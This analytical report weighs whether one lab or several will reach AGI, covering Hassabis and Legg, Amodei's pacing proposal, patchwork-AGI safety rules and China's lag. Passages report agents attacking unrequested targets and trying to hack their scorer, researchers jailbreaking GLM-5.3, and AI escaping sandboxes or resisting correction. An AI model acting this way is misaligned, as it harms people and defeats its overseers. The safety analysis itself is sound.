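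The worry about unsafe systems applies with or without a hard takeoff, because a badly controlled AGI could cause a disaster even if a better one were only a month away. The point about values depends more on how long the lead lasts. If five labs from different countries released AGI within a few months of each other, people could choose between them and no single lab's values would need to prevail. The first builder's values matter most if nobody catches up, or if later developers copy the first design, much as Hassabis had imagined at Google I/O two weeks earlier.

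Hassabis was thinking at least partly of Western values. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that "we can't take for granted anymore" that democratic values will win out. A Chinese developer could make the same argument about Chinese values, which would give both countries a reason to hurry.

When Fridman asked Hassabis for the probability that Google DeepMind would win, he said that winning was the wrong way to look at something so consequential, though he admitted that games and competition were a large part of his mindset. He said that everyone at the leading edge had a responsibility to bring the technology safely into the world. He also said that if AGI needed another breakthrough, "I would back us to be the place that does that".

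### Whether he expects several labs to arrive together

Since 2023, Hassabis does not seem to have directly forecast that several labs or countries will reach AGI at about the same time. He came closest in his remark to Levy, but there he only described what would follow if they did.

Hassabis has often talked, though, as if he expected others to build AGI too. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, since otherwise nations will compete. Two months later he told Perrigo that cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in "the final steps of AGI" kept him up at night. He told Fridman that he tried to stay on good terms with the heads of the other leading labs because they would need ways to talk to one another when things got more serious. He has also said that China's models are only months behind the best Western ones.

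Hassabis may well have a forecast about whether one lab will win, but none of these remarks requires one. He could want rules as a precaution, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Even if he thought one lab would probably win, he would have every reason to want rules in place before he knew which lab it was.

Some of his comments even point towards a growing lead. In a 2026 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribed, he said that labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years. He had told Fridman that inventing things is harder than following fast. While progress comes mainly from scaling up known methods, followers with enough money can stay close, but if it starts to depend on new ideas, the labs that have them can pull ahead until others work them out. Hassabis also believes that Google is the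 best place to come up with such ideas. He told Fridman that Google and DeepMind had produced perhaps 80 to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, so he is not a neutral judge of whether inventors will have the edge.

Even if several labs did reach AGI within months of one another, a hard takeoff could still leave a single winner.

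## Shane Legg and the DeepMind Institute

Shane Legg was worried about AGI safety well before he co-founded a company to build AGI. At a TED conference in October, Legg and Anderson discussed when AGI might arrive and how to build it safely and ethically (*The transformative potential of AGI*, 2023). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Legg harder the same year in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, asking whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Legg's answer bears on how many developers are likely to reach AGI.

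### Whether AGI would have come anyway

Legg found the overall effect hard to judge. He thought DeepMind had lent safety research some credibility when AGI was still a fringe term, because it was the first AGI company and had always had a safety group and published its work. Hiring for the group was difficult. Around 2013, its first recruit would work on safety only part-time because he feared that dropping capabilities research would hurt his career.

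He also accepted that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities. AlphaGo had changed some people's minds about AI, and the company could take on bigger projects than most academic groups. But ImageNet, the image collection that drew a lot of investment into the field, came from elsewhere, and other developers had plenty of money too. "Maybe we've sped things up a bit," Legg said, but he thought much of it would have happened before long anyway, because researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has just had a similar one.

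If the last steps to AGI go the same way, the second developer won't be far behind the first, though Legg was talking about the past and didn't make that forecast. His argument is also convenient for anyone who has helped speed up a dangerous technology. It is strongest when researchers talk openly. When Patel asked how Google DeepMind trained its newest models, Legg said he couldn't tell him much, except that the lab scaled up roughly as others did but with "our own different tricks and techniques". The more of these tricks each lab keeps secret, the longer its rivals may take to rediscover them.

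Legg's reasons for expecting AGI soon don't depend on any one company either. In about 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find some. In 2011 he published a forecast for human-level AI as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of late dates. It peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, which puts the date with even odds at about 2027. He told Patel in 2023 that the chance of AGI by 2028 was 50%, so his forecast had moved by about a year in twelve years. On this reasoning, closing any single lab would delay AGI only until another lab with enough chips and data caught up.

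Patel also asked whether labs should set thresholds in advance for pausing or slowing down if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safety measures. Legg thought this was sensible but difficult to turn into concrete rules. Anthropic had published something of the kind, and his own lab was thinking about it.

Legg's safety plan concerned a single system. He thought that trying to contain a very capable AGI would probably fail, so developers should build one that reasons through the consequences of its options and picks the most ethical one, while people check its reasoning. He thought society and ethicists should decide which ethics it followed. But with several developers in several countries, different societies could give different answers, and a developer could skip the checks.

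### Between minimal and full AGI

In December 2025, Legg explained his scale of minimal and full AGI to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He now calls what he had defined as AGI for Patel "minimal AGI". So his even odds for 2028 had stayed the same for two years, while Hassabis's forecasts had changed.

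Legg expects full AGI to come three to six years after minimal AGI, which affects whether there will be a single winner. If rivals trail the leader by less than a year, several labs will have minimal AGI long before anyone has full AGI. A gap that long also implies that the first minimal AGI won't immediately set off a hard takeoff. Hassabis, by contrast, has left the speed of takeoff open.

Legg and thirteen co-authors also wrote a long study of what might follow AGI, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* defines artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and describes four routes to it. Developers could scale AGI up, find a new approach to AI, combine many agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) into collectives, or let AI improve itself. All four could happen at once, but they favour different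 developers. Scaling favours whoever can buy the most chips, while a new approach favours its inventor until others copy it. Self-improvement could favour the leader most of all, and collectives could draw on systems from many companies.

The study's cost estimates are evidence against a lasting winner. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware makes computing about 1.5 times cheaper and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs about threefold. They round the combined effect down to a fourfold fall in cost per year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They forecast that today's AI abilities will become a commodity and that customers will be able to switch suppliers easily. A company that reached AGI first would therefore find it hard to keep charging for the same abilities.

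They make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where using last year's model may mean losing. The company or country with the best system could therefore keep a military advantage even while everyone else had cheap access to older ones. Falling costs also make rules harder to maintain. If only five developers can afford to run a dangerous system, a regulator can watch all five, but eight years later the same job might cost about $15,000.

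The study treats self-improvement as uncertain, much as Hassabis has. Nobody knows when bottlenecks would slow down automated AI research, and Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how much of that research AI does. In November, Genewein (2026) presented the four routes to a wider audience in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute.

### What the institute is for

The institute opened on 16 September 2026, with Legg as its managing editor. Its three directors, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, wrote in their launch essay that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected "those gaps to be closed soon", as Constantin reports. They named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns and possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes them as saying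 they started the institute because society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to respond.

A disclaimer on the DeepMind Institute's home page describes the institute's essays as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas. This lets Google's researchers disagree with one another in public without committing Google to anything they propose. One of the first essays was Hassabis's July 2026 framework for testing frontier models, which he had first posted on X. It now carries the same disclaimer, even though Hassabis is the lab's chair.

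In interviews for the launch, Manyika, one of the directors, told Curi that he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody would use the technology. Legg, another director, said science was international too, and that a breakthrough in China, Japan or the United States was the work of "a global community". Neither predicted who would build AGI. Manyika's reason for common rules would hold even if only one company built AGI, since its AGI could still affect people everywhere. Legg was describing how scientists share discoveries, and his point applies less to the commercial secrets he had declined to discuss with Patel.

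### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days before the launch, Dario Amodei had published an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down. Ball (2026) describes it as a reversal in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei still thought the 2023 open letter demanding a pause had been premature, because models at the time couldn't act as coherent agents or carry out cyberattacks. Two developments had since changed his mind. AI systems across the industry, including Anthropic's, were getting better at building their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was scoring them.

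More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Legg was more guarded, telling the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls and that Amodei's call was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", as Constantin relays. He didn't predict that labs would slow down or promise that Google would. The decision wasn't his, since Kavukcuoglu had been running the lab for six weeks by then.

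Constantin describes the proposal as slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it, while The Straits Times describes it as slowing their development. The difference matters because a lab that delays a release can still use the unreleased model to build the next one. It might even extend its lead, since rivals can't study or copy a model they haven't seen. To slow self-improvement, labs also have to limit how they use their models internally.

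Amodei addressed this in a second essay in November. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. The company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

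Häggström, who thinks the labs should stop altogether, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears, in which case the waits would add only 84 days.

A fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up, though. In the earlier example of a hard takeoff, where each generation takes half as long as the last, any number of generations can fit into a year, but with a 14-day wait between them, only three do. After that, no generation can take less than 14 days, however good the AI gets. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait, so the wait would slow progress less than this. It would also slow only the labs that adopt it, and a rival that ignored it would continue the takeoff at full speed while they waited.

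### General intelligence spread across many agents

After its launch, the institute published several essays about AGI as a group of systems. In the first, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. They compare this with the evolution of multicellular life and of human culture, both of which depended on cooperation. Six months earlier, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) had called the popular picture of one giant mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong".

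The comparison with evolution is weak evidence about engineering, because a developer can train a bigger model, an option that cells didn't have. In *Agent networks*, Neely (2026) picks out a more practical argument from the essay, which is that software that divides work among several models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

Legg has also moved in this direction. In 2023 he proposed recognising AGI by giving one machine a broad set of tests and then letting people look for ordinary tasks it failed. By October 2026 he had co-written an essay on why it is not enough to test AI systems working alone. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that the economy will change when agents can coordinate well, and that the skill of individual systems is only part of what matters.

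Google DeepMind researchers had worked out in December 2025 what this might mean for safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that developers designed most safety methods for one powerful system, which its builder can test and correct before release. They call the alternative "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own.

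Their example is a financial report. One agent takes the job and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures and a fourth, which can run code, analyses the trends. The first agent then writes the summary. Together they produce a report that none of them could have produced alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage this division of labour, since businesses have little reason to pay for the best model when a cheap specialist is good enough. Common protocols that let agents find and call on one another make the division easier.

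The number of agents in an AGI is separate from the number of companies behind it. If the four agents came from four companies, an AGI might exist even though no single company had built it. If they were four copies of one company's model, that company would own the whole AGI.

A patchwork would also be hard to notice. It might emerge with no clear starting point, or appear suddenly when somebody introduced better software for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member could, and for clusters that begin to work together permanently.

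Part of Tomašev and colleagues' case is now weaker. In 2025 they stressed that individual models had uneven abilities and that most couldn't reliably handle software tasks longer than three hours. Genewein and colleagues now list an AI project that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. If single systems keep improving like this, one of them may become general before any network does. But the rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose would still be useful, because individual AGIs will also deal with one another.

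### Rules for what happens between agents

Those rules build on the idea of a "sandbox economy", which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) introduced. In this market, agents trade services, and designers can separate it from the human economy to varying degrees. If left alone, such a market would probably develop unplanned and have no real boundary. Tomašev and colleagues want to build one deliberately, with controlled connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure.

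Every agent would carry a digital identity that linked it to a legal owner. Before taking a risky job, it would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt trading when activity spiked. If a group's abilities suddenly jumped, the operators could cut its computing power or switch off tools that let agents modify themselves. Each agent would also have to meet safety standards. Human overseers would watch the whole market, and courts and insurers would deal with harm.

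Tomašev and colleagues see a risk of a race to the bottom between agents too, because safety checks take time and computing power. They propose safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. This could work when an unsafe agent mainly harms its customer, but customers have little reason to pay more to protect other people. To prevent those harms, the market would need mandatory rules or the taxes on harmful side effects that they also suggest.

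The researchers think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its agents' dealings are visible from outside while a model's internal reasoning is opaque. This holds only if the agents stay inside the market. The researchers admit that every useful connection to the real world is also a possible way out, and that a capable system could overwhelm the people checking its actions. Their layers of protection are also strongest when they fail for different reasons. If most of the agents were copies of one model, a single flaw could get through several layers at once.

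A single winner could also emerge inside the network if one group of agents gained so much money and computing power that it outcompeted the others and resisted attempts to correct it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to limit how much any agent, group or owner can accumulate. But whoever takes control of the system that enforces these limits could switch the protections off or use them as weapons.

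The paper recommends that governments adopt basic safety standards for every agent market, perhaps with ways of verifying compliance, so that no country becomes a safe haven for dangerous agents. Standards that apply only to companies training frontier models would leave a gap, because someone could assemble a patchwork AGI from ordinary agents even after every developer had passed its tests.

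## How far behind China is said to be

Since December 2025 Hassabis has said that Chinese AI models trail the best Western ones by months. If the lag is that short, safety rules that cover only Western labs leave out developers whose models will soon be able to do nearly the same things.

### What Hassabis has said

Hassabis's remarks in Paris on 10 February 2025 were about cost. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just alarmed investors with a model that it said it had trained on older Nvidia chips, using $5.6 million of computing. Sun and Mackenzie (2025), in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*, report that Hassabis thought DeepSeek had counted only the final training round. He saw no "silver bullet" in its technology, and said it seemed to have relied on some Western models "to distill from", which means training a model to imitate another model's answers to a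 large number of questions. He gave no figure for the lag, and his criticisms could all apply to a model almost as good as the leader's.

On 4 December 2025, at an Axios summit in San Francisco, he put China's lag at "months as opposed to years". In mid-January 2026 he told CNBC's podcast *The Tech Download*, "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He added that Chinese models were closer than people had expected a year or two before. The same month he told Bloomberg and the Financial Times that the gap was about six months.

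These were estimates of where China stood at the time. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) turned the CNBC remark into a forecast, reporting that it was a matter of months "before that gap is closed", but a country that is six months behind can stay that far behind for years.

His later remarks were vaguer. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April as saying that his lab was only one actor, alongside five or six other leaders and "the Chinese labs". According to McDowell's transcript, he said at Stanford in May that everyone could access roughly what was going on in the frontier labs with "a delay of just a few months". He was explaining why young people in India like AI, and he meant the delay between a lab's own work and the public's access to it, not how far behind China is.

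### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, researchers choose a test, find the date when each side first reached a given score, and calculate the time between the two dates. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

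His example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

After that the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December it was 93 days, which is where Raschka's figure of about three months comes from. The lag could also be measured to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro but had not yet released the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That would make it 52 days.

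The same model and the same test therefore give a lag of 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on how it is measured. Moonshot took 52 days to offer a model as good as Fable 5.1, and it was 64 days before one could be downloaded. In December, the best downloadable model matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier.

### Why the answers differ

Using a different test changes the estimated lag more. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on its first day. Fable 5.1, which it had only matched on the other index, scored 53. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, so the lag on this index would have to be measured from the release of Opus 5.5.

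Estimates of the lag vary more for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, CAISI found it similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of four months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2 with the newer GPT-5.4 and got a lag of 3.4 months.

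Tests with published questions tend to understate how far behind trailing developers are, because developers can tune their models to the tests and the questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4-ai.

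Measuring a lag in months makes little sense on some tests. In July 2026, US and UK government institutes tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 such successes with their safeguards off. K3's score of zero doesn't show how many months behind it was, because much older models would score zero too. Yet K3 ranked third in the world on the Intelligence Index that month.

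Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon and Anthropic are both American, so some of any open-weight lag must come from differences between companies and from what they choose to publish. If a Chinese lab has a better model that it keeps closed, China's true lag is shorter than the open-weight figure.

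Unreleased Western models, however, can make China's real lag longer than the public one. Raschka warns that labs may have reached his scores earlier in private, and Hassabis's remark at Stanford suggests they usually do. Suppose Western labs finish a model three months before releasing it, and Chinese labs finish theirs one month before. If the public lag is three months, the real lag is five. The real lag matters more for who reaches AGI first, since labs can use unreleased models in their own research.

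### How his figures compare

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the average for the first months of 2026 at four. Its researchers found longer lags on narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a cyber lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

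| Source | What it compared with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
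| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 months |

"A matter of months" fits every row, but it could mean almost anything from two months to eleven. "About six months" is more specific, so it is easier to get wrong. It was double Epoch AI's average from the previous October, but it agrees with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and with the cyber measurements. Hassabis also knew about his own lab's unreleased work, which would make the gap look longer to him than to people comparing public models.

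The lag shrank a lot after 2024 but has not clearly shrunk since late 2025. By yaroslavvb's measure, it was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months for the leading Chinese models of 2026. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, also lowered his estimate. In *What comes next with open models*, he wrote that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind, but when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, he suggested that the gap had fallen to perhaps 3 to 5 months.

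People have been quick to extend that trend to zero. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who spoke of a gap of "weeks". Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, predicted that an open model would draw level on that date. On the same date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

### Catching up and inventing

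Hassabis also said on CNBC that Chinese labs had not shown they could push beyond the frontier. He questioned whether they could come up with an advance like the transformer, according to investingLive. "To invent something is about 100 times harder than it is to copy it," he said, as quoted in Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the interview. This doesn't follow from his first claim, because a lab could stay three months behind for years without inventing anything important. An inventive lab could also fall behind because it ran out of money.

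How Chinese results since January 2026 bear on the second claim depends on what counts as going beyond the frontier. If it means scoring higher than every Western model, Moonshot has come close. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, though Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Three months later, K3.1 Pro came second on the Intelligence Index, ahead of every model Google had released.

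New methods would be stronger evidence, and Moonshot has at least one. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, which it passes to the next layer. Moonshot's "attention residuals" let a layer choose which earlier outputs to draw on. In the company's experiments, a model with the version used in K3 matched a standard model with 20% less training compute. This is a modest improvement, equal to about ten or eleven weeks of ordinary progress if better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

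Other gains came from doing more of what already worked. Lambert described K3 as a case of a lab "executing on scaling the known areas", such as data and algorithms. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's August announcement about its own model: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to carry out tasks.

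So Hassabis's second claim has held up if the standard is a breakthrough as large as the transformer, but most Western labs wouldn't meet that standard either. OpenAI took the lead in 2022 with an architecture that came from Google, which suggests that a Chinese lab could also lead without making such a breakthrough. His claim matters more if he is right that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs of that size.

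### Distillation and chips

The American government could try to lengthen the lag by stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models, or by denying them chips. How well either would work depends on why the lag is short.

A lab that distils a rival's model skips much of the trial and error that went into it. Sun and Mackenzie reported that in February 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group tied to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data in this way. Hassabis gave no specifics to support his own suspicion.

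Chinese models have roughly followed American releases by a few months and rarely passed them. That is what one would expect if distillation explained most of China's progress, but also if competent labs were reading the same papers and had fewer chips. Moonshot gives a different explanation for K3.1 Pro, saying it used far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own graded attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Z.ai's statement about post-training doesn't rule out distillation, because labs can distil during post-training as well.

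Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation, but not that distillation is unimportant. It was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Z.ai therefore had little opportunity to copy its answers, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar skills within months. Z.ai could still have learned from other strong models that were on sale by then.

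Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The crackdown is a better test of whether distillation mattered, because if it did and the crackdown works, the lag should grow during 2027. K3.1 Pro isn't evidence either way, because Moonshot had finished it by October.

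The dispute over chips is sharper. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but in January 2026 the US government was moving to allow sales of the H200, which is one step below them. Amodei told Bloomberg at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026).

On CNBC that month, by contrast, Hassabis attributed the lack of Chinese breakthroughs more to "mentality" than to hardware. Stellar Moments takes him to mean that export controls are not the main bottleneck, since DeepSeek came near the frontier without Nvidia's best chips. But he was explaining why Chinese labs had not invented more, and neither Stellar Moments nor investingLive quotes him for or against the controls, so neither shows that he opposes them.

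Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put more weight on hardware. TechCentral.ie reports that he gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American giants within three to five years, because of the difference in computing infrastructure. A shortage of chips could also partly explain what looks from London like a cautious mentality. Researchers with few chips have to use them for methods they know will work, while those with plenty can test strange ideas that will probably fail.

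The evidence so far suggests that a shortage of chips limits Chinese labs but does not hold them far back. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Moonshot lacked computing to serve customers, and it could ease that shortage by letting other companies run the published weights. Lambert was surprised that the closed labs' much larger computing budgets had not widened their lead. Amazon, which faces no export controls, released an open-weight model a month later that was weaker than Moonshot's.

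Chips could matter more if AI systems take over AI research. A lab would then need computing power to run thousands of these systems as well as to train models, and it couldn't outsource that work as easily as it can outsource serving customers.

### Rules that only Western labs follow

Mythos Preview is also an example of a precaution that only one side took. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it to selected defenders because it expected other developers to catch up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so within five months. The restriction didn't stop the capability from spreading, but it gave the defenders time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

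Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found the model dangerous. They used it to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

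Publishing the weights makes this harder to fix. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however good they are. A Western rule that made every American lab refuse dangerous requests would protect the public only until someone published a model of similar ability, which takes three to seven months on the 2026 figures.

Chinese labs take some precautions. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro, deliberately reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. A long lag in cybersecurity may therefore partly reflect caution. Common standards would also have some existing practice to build on in China, although two companies' choices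 about two models do not establish a rule.

How much of their lead Western labs would lose under a Western-only rule depends on what the rule delays. If it required one month of outside testing before each release, every Western release would come a month later. China's lag in public releases would fall from three months to two, but it would not keep shrinking with each new model. The effect of a ban on training stronger models would grow for as long as the ban lasted. If Chinese labs kept their pace, they would catch up after three months and then take the lead.

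If Chinese labs depend on distilling Western models and copying Western ideas, they would slow down once they caught up, because there would be nothing new to copy. Hassabis's claim that the lag is short makes a Western pause look risky for the West, but his claim that Chinese labs have not yet shown they can invent makes it look safer. Anyone who relies on the second claim has to assume that these labs can't invent, which goes further than what he said.

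Hassabis has not drawn that conclusion. He told Axios in Paris in February 2025 that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said broad agreement on rules seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and pointed to climate change as an example.

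## International bodies proposed from 2023 to 2025

Hassabis had already compared AI with climate change in October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, that the world must take the dangers of AI as seriously as global warming. Countries had taken too long to coordinate on the climate, he said, and must not delay as long with AI.

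He named three existing organisations that governments could learn from, in the order he thought the AI versions should come. The first would be something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports on the science. He would then "like to see eventually" a "Cern for AI safety", an international research laboratory. After that, an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) might "one day" audit AI projects. He also told The Guardian that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI, and that AGI was still a long way off.

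Researchers at his lab had worked through similar ideas three months earlier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions and the problems each would face. Three of the eleven authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and most of the others were at universities. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a summary for the lab's website, Ho (2023) warned that AI would be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. He recommended deciding which risks and benefits countries needed to manage together before choosing an organisation to do it.

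### A scientific panel like the IPCC

The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing experiments, and reports to governments without telling them which policies to choose. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives and scientists approve the key documents line by line, and any change must fit the underlying scientific report.

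Ho and colleagues' version is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would try to establish what experts agree on about the technology's opportunities and dangers. Such a panel would be useful whether one developer or many were heading for AGI. It was also the easiest of Hassabis's ideas to support. Schmidt and Suleyman had proposed one a week before his interview, and The Guardian reported that British officials liked the idea but were thought to want the UN to run it.

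Ho and colleagues point out that in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, so the commission might have to organise conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. Politics would also be harder to keep out than in climate science, because AI risk had no large, established discipline to help scientists resist pressure from the governments that nominate them. Wider membership would make the commission more legitimate but would also make it harder for its members to agree.

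The IPCC is a poor model for anyone worried about delay. Governments set it up in 1988 and adopted a climate convention in 1992, but the first climate treaty with binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. On the same timetable, an AI panel set up in 2023 might lead to a first treaty by 2027 but not to binding limits until 2040, well after Hassabis expected AGI. In April 2025 he told Perrigo that he didn't expect collective action to come quickly enough to solve climate change, and that only new technology would solve it.

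Countries at Bletchley carried out part of his first step by commissioning the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, chaired. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two weeks later, governments at the Paris AI summit failed to agree even on a general declaration, which suggests that the lack of a shared scientific report had not been the main obstacle to agreement.

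### A laboratory like CERN

Governments jointly fund CERN because no university could afford its equipment, which includes a particle accelerator 27 kilometres around. Physicists from many countries share the machines, and CERN's founding convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

Hassabis has used the Cern comparison for two different projects. His 2023 "Cern for AI safety" would research safety, while companies could keep building AGI separately. Ho and colleagues call this kind of laboratory an AI Safety Project. It would have a great deal of computing power, hire leading experts and borrow models from the companies to work out how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

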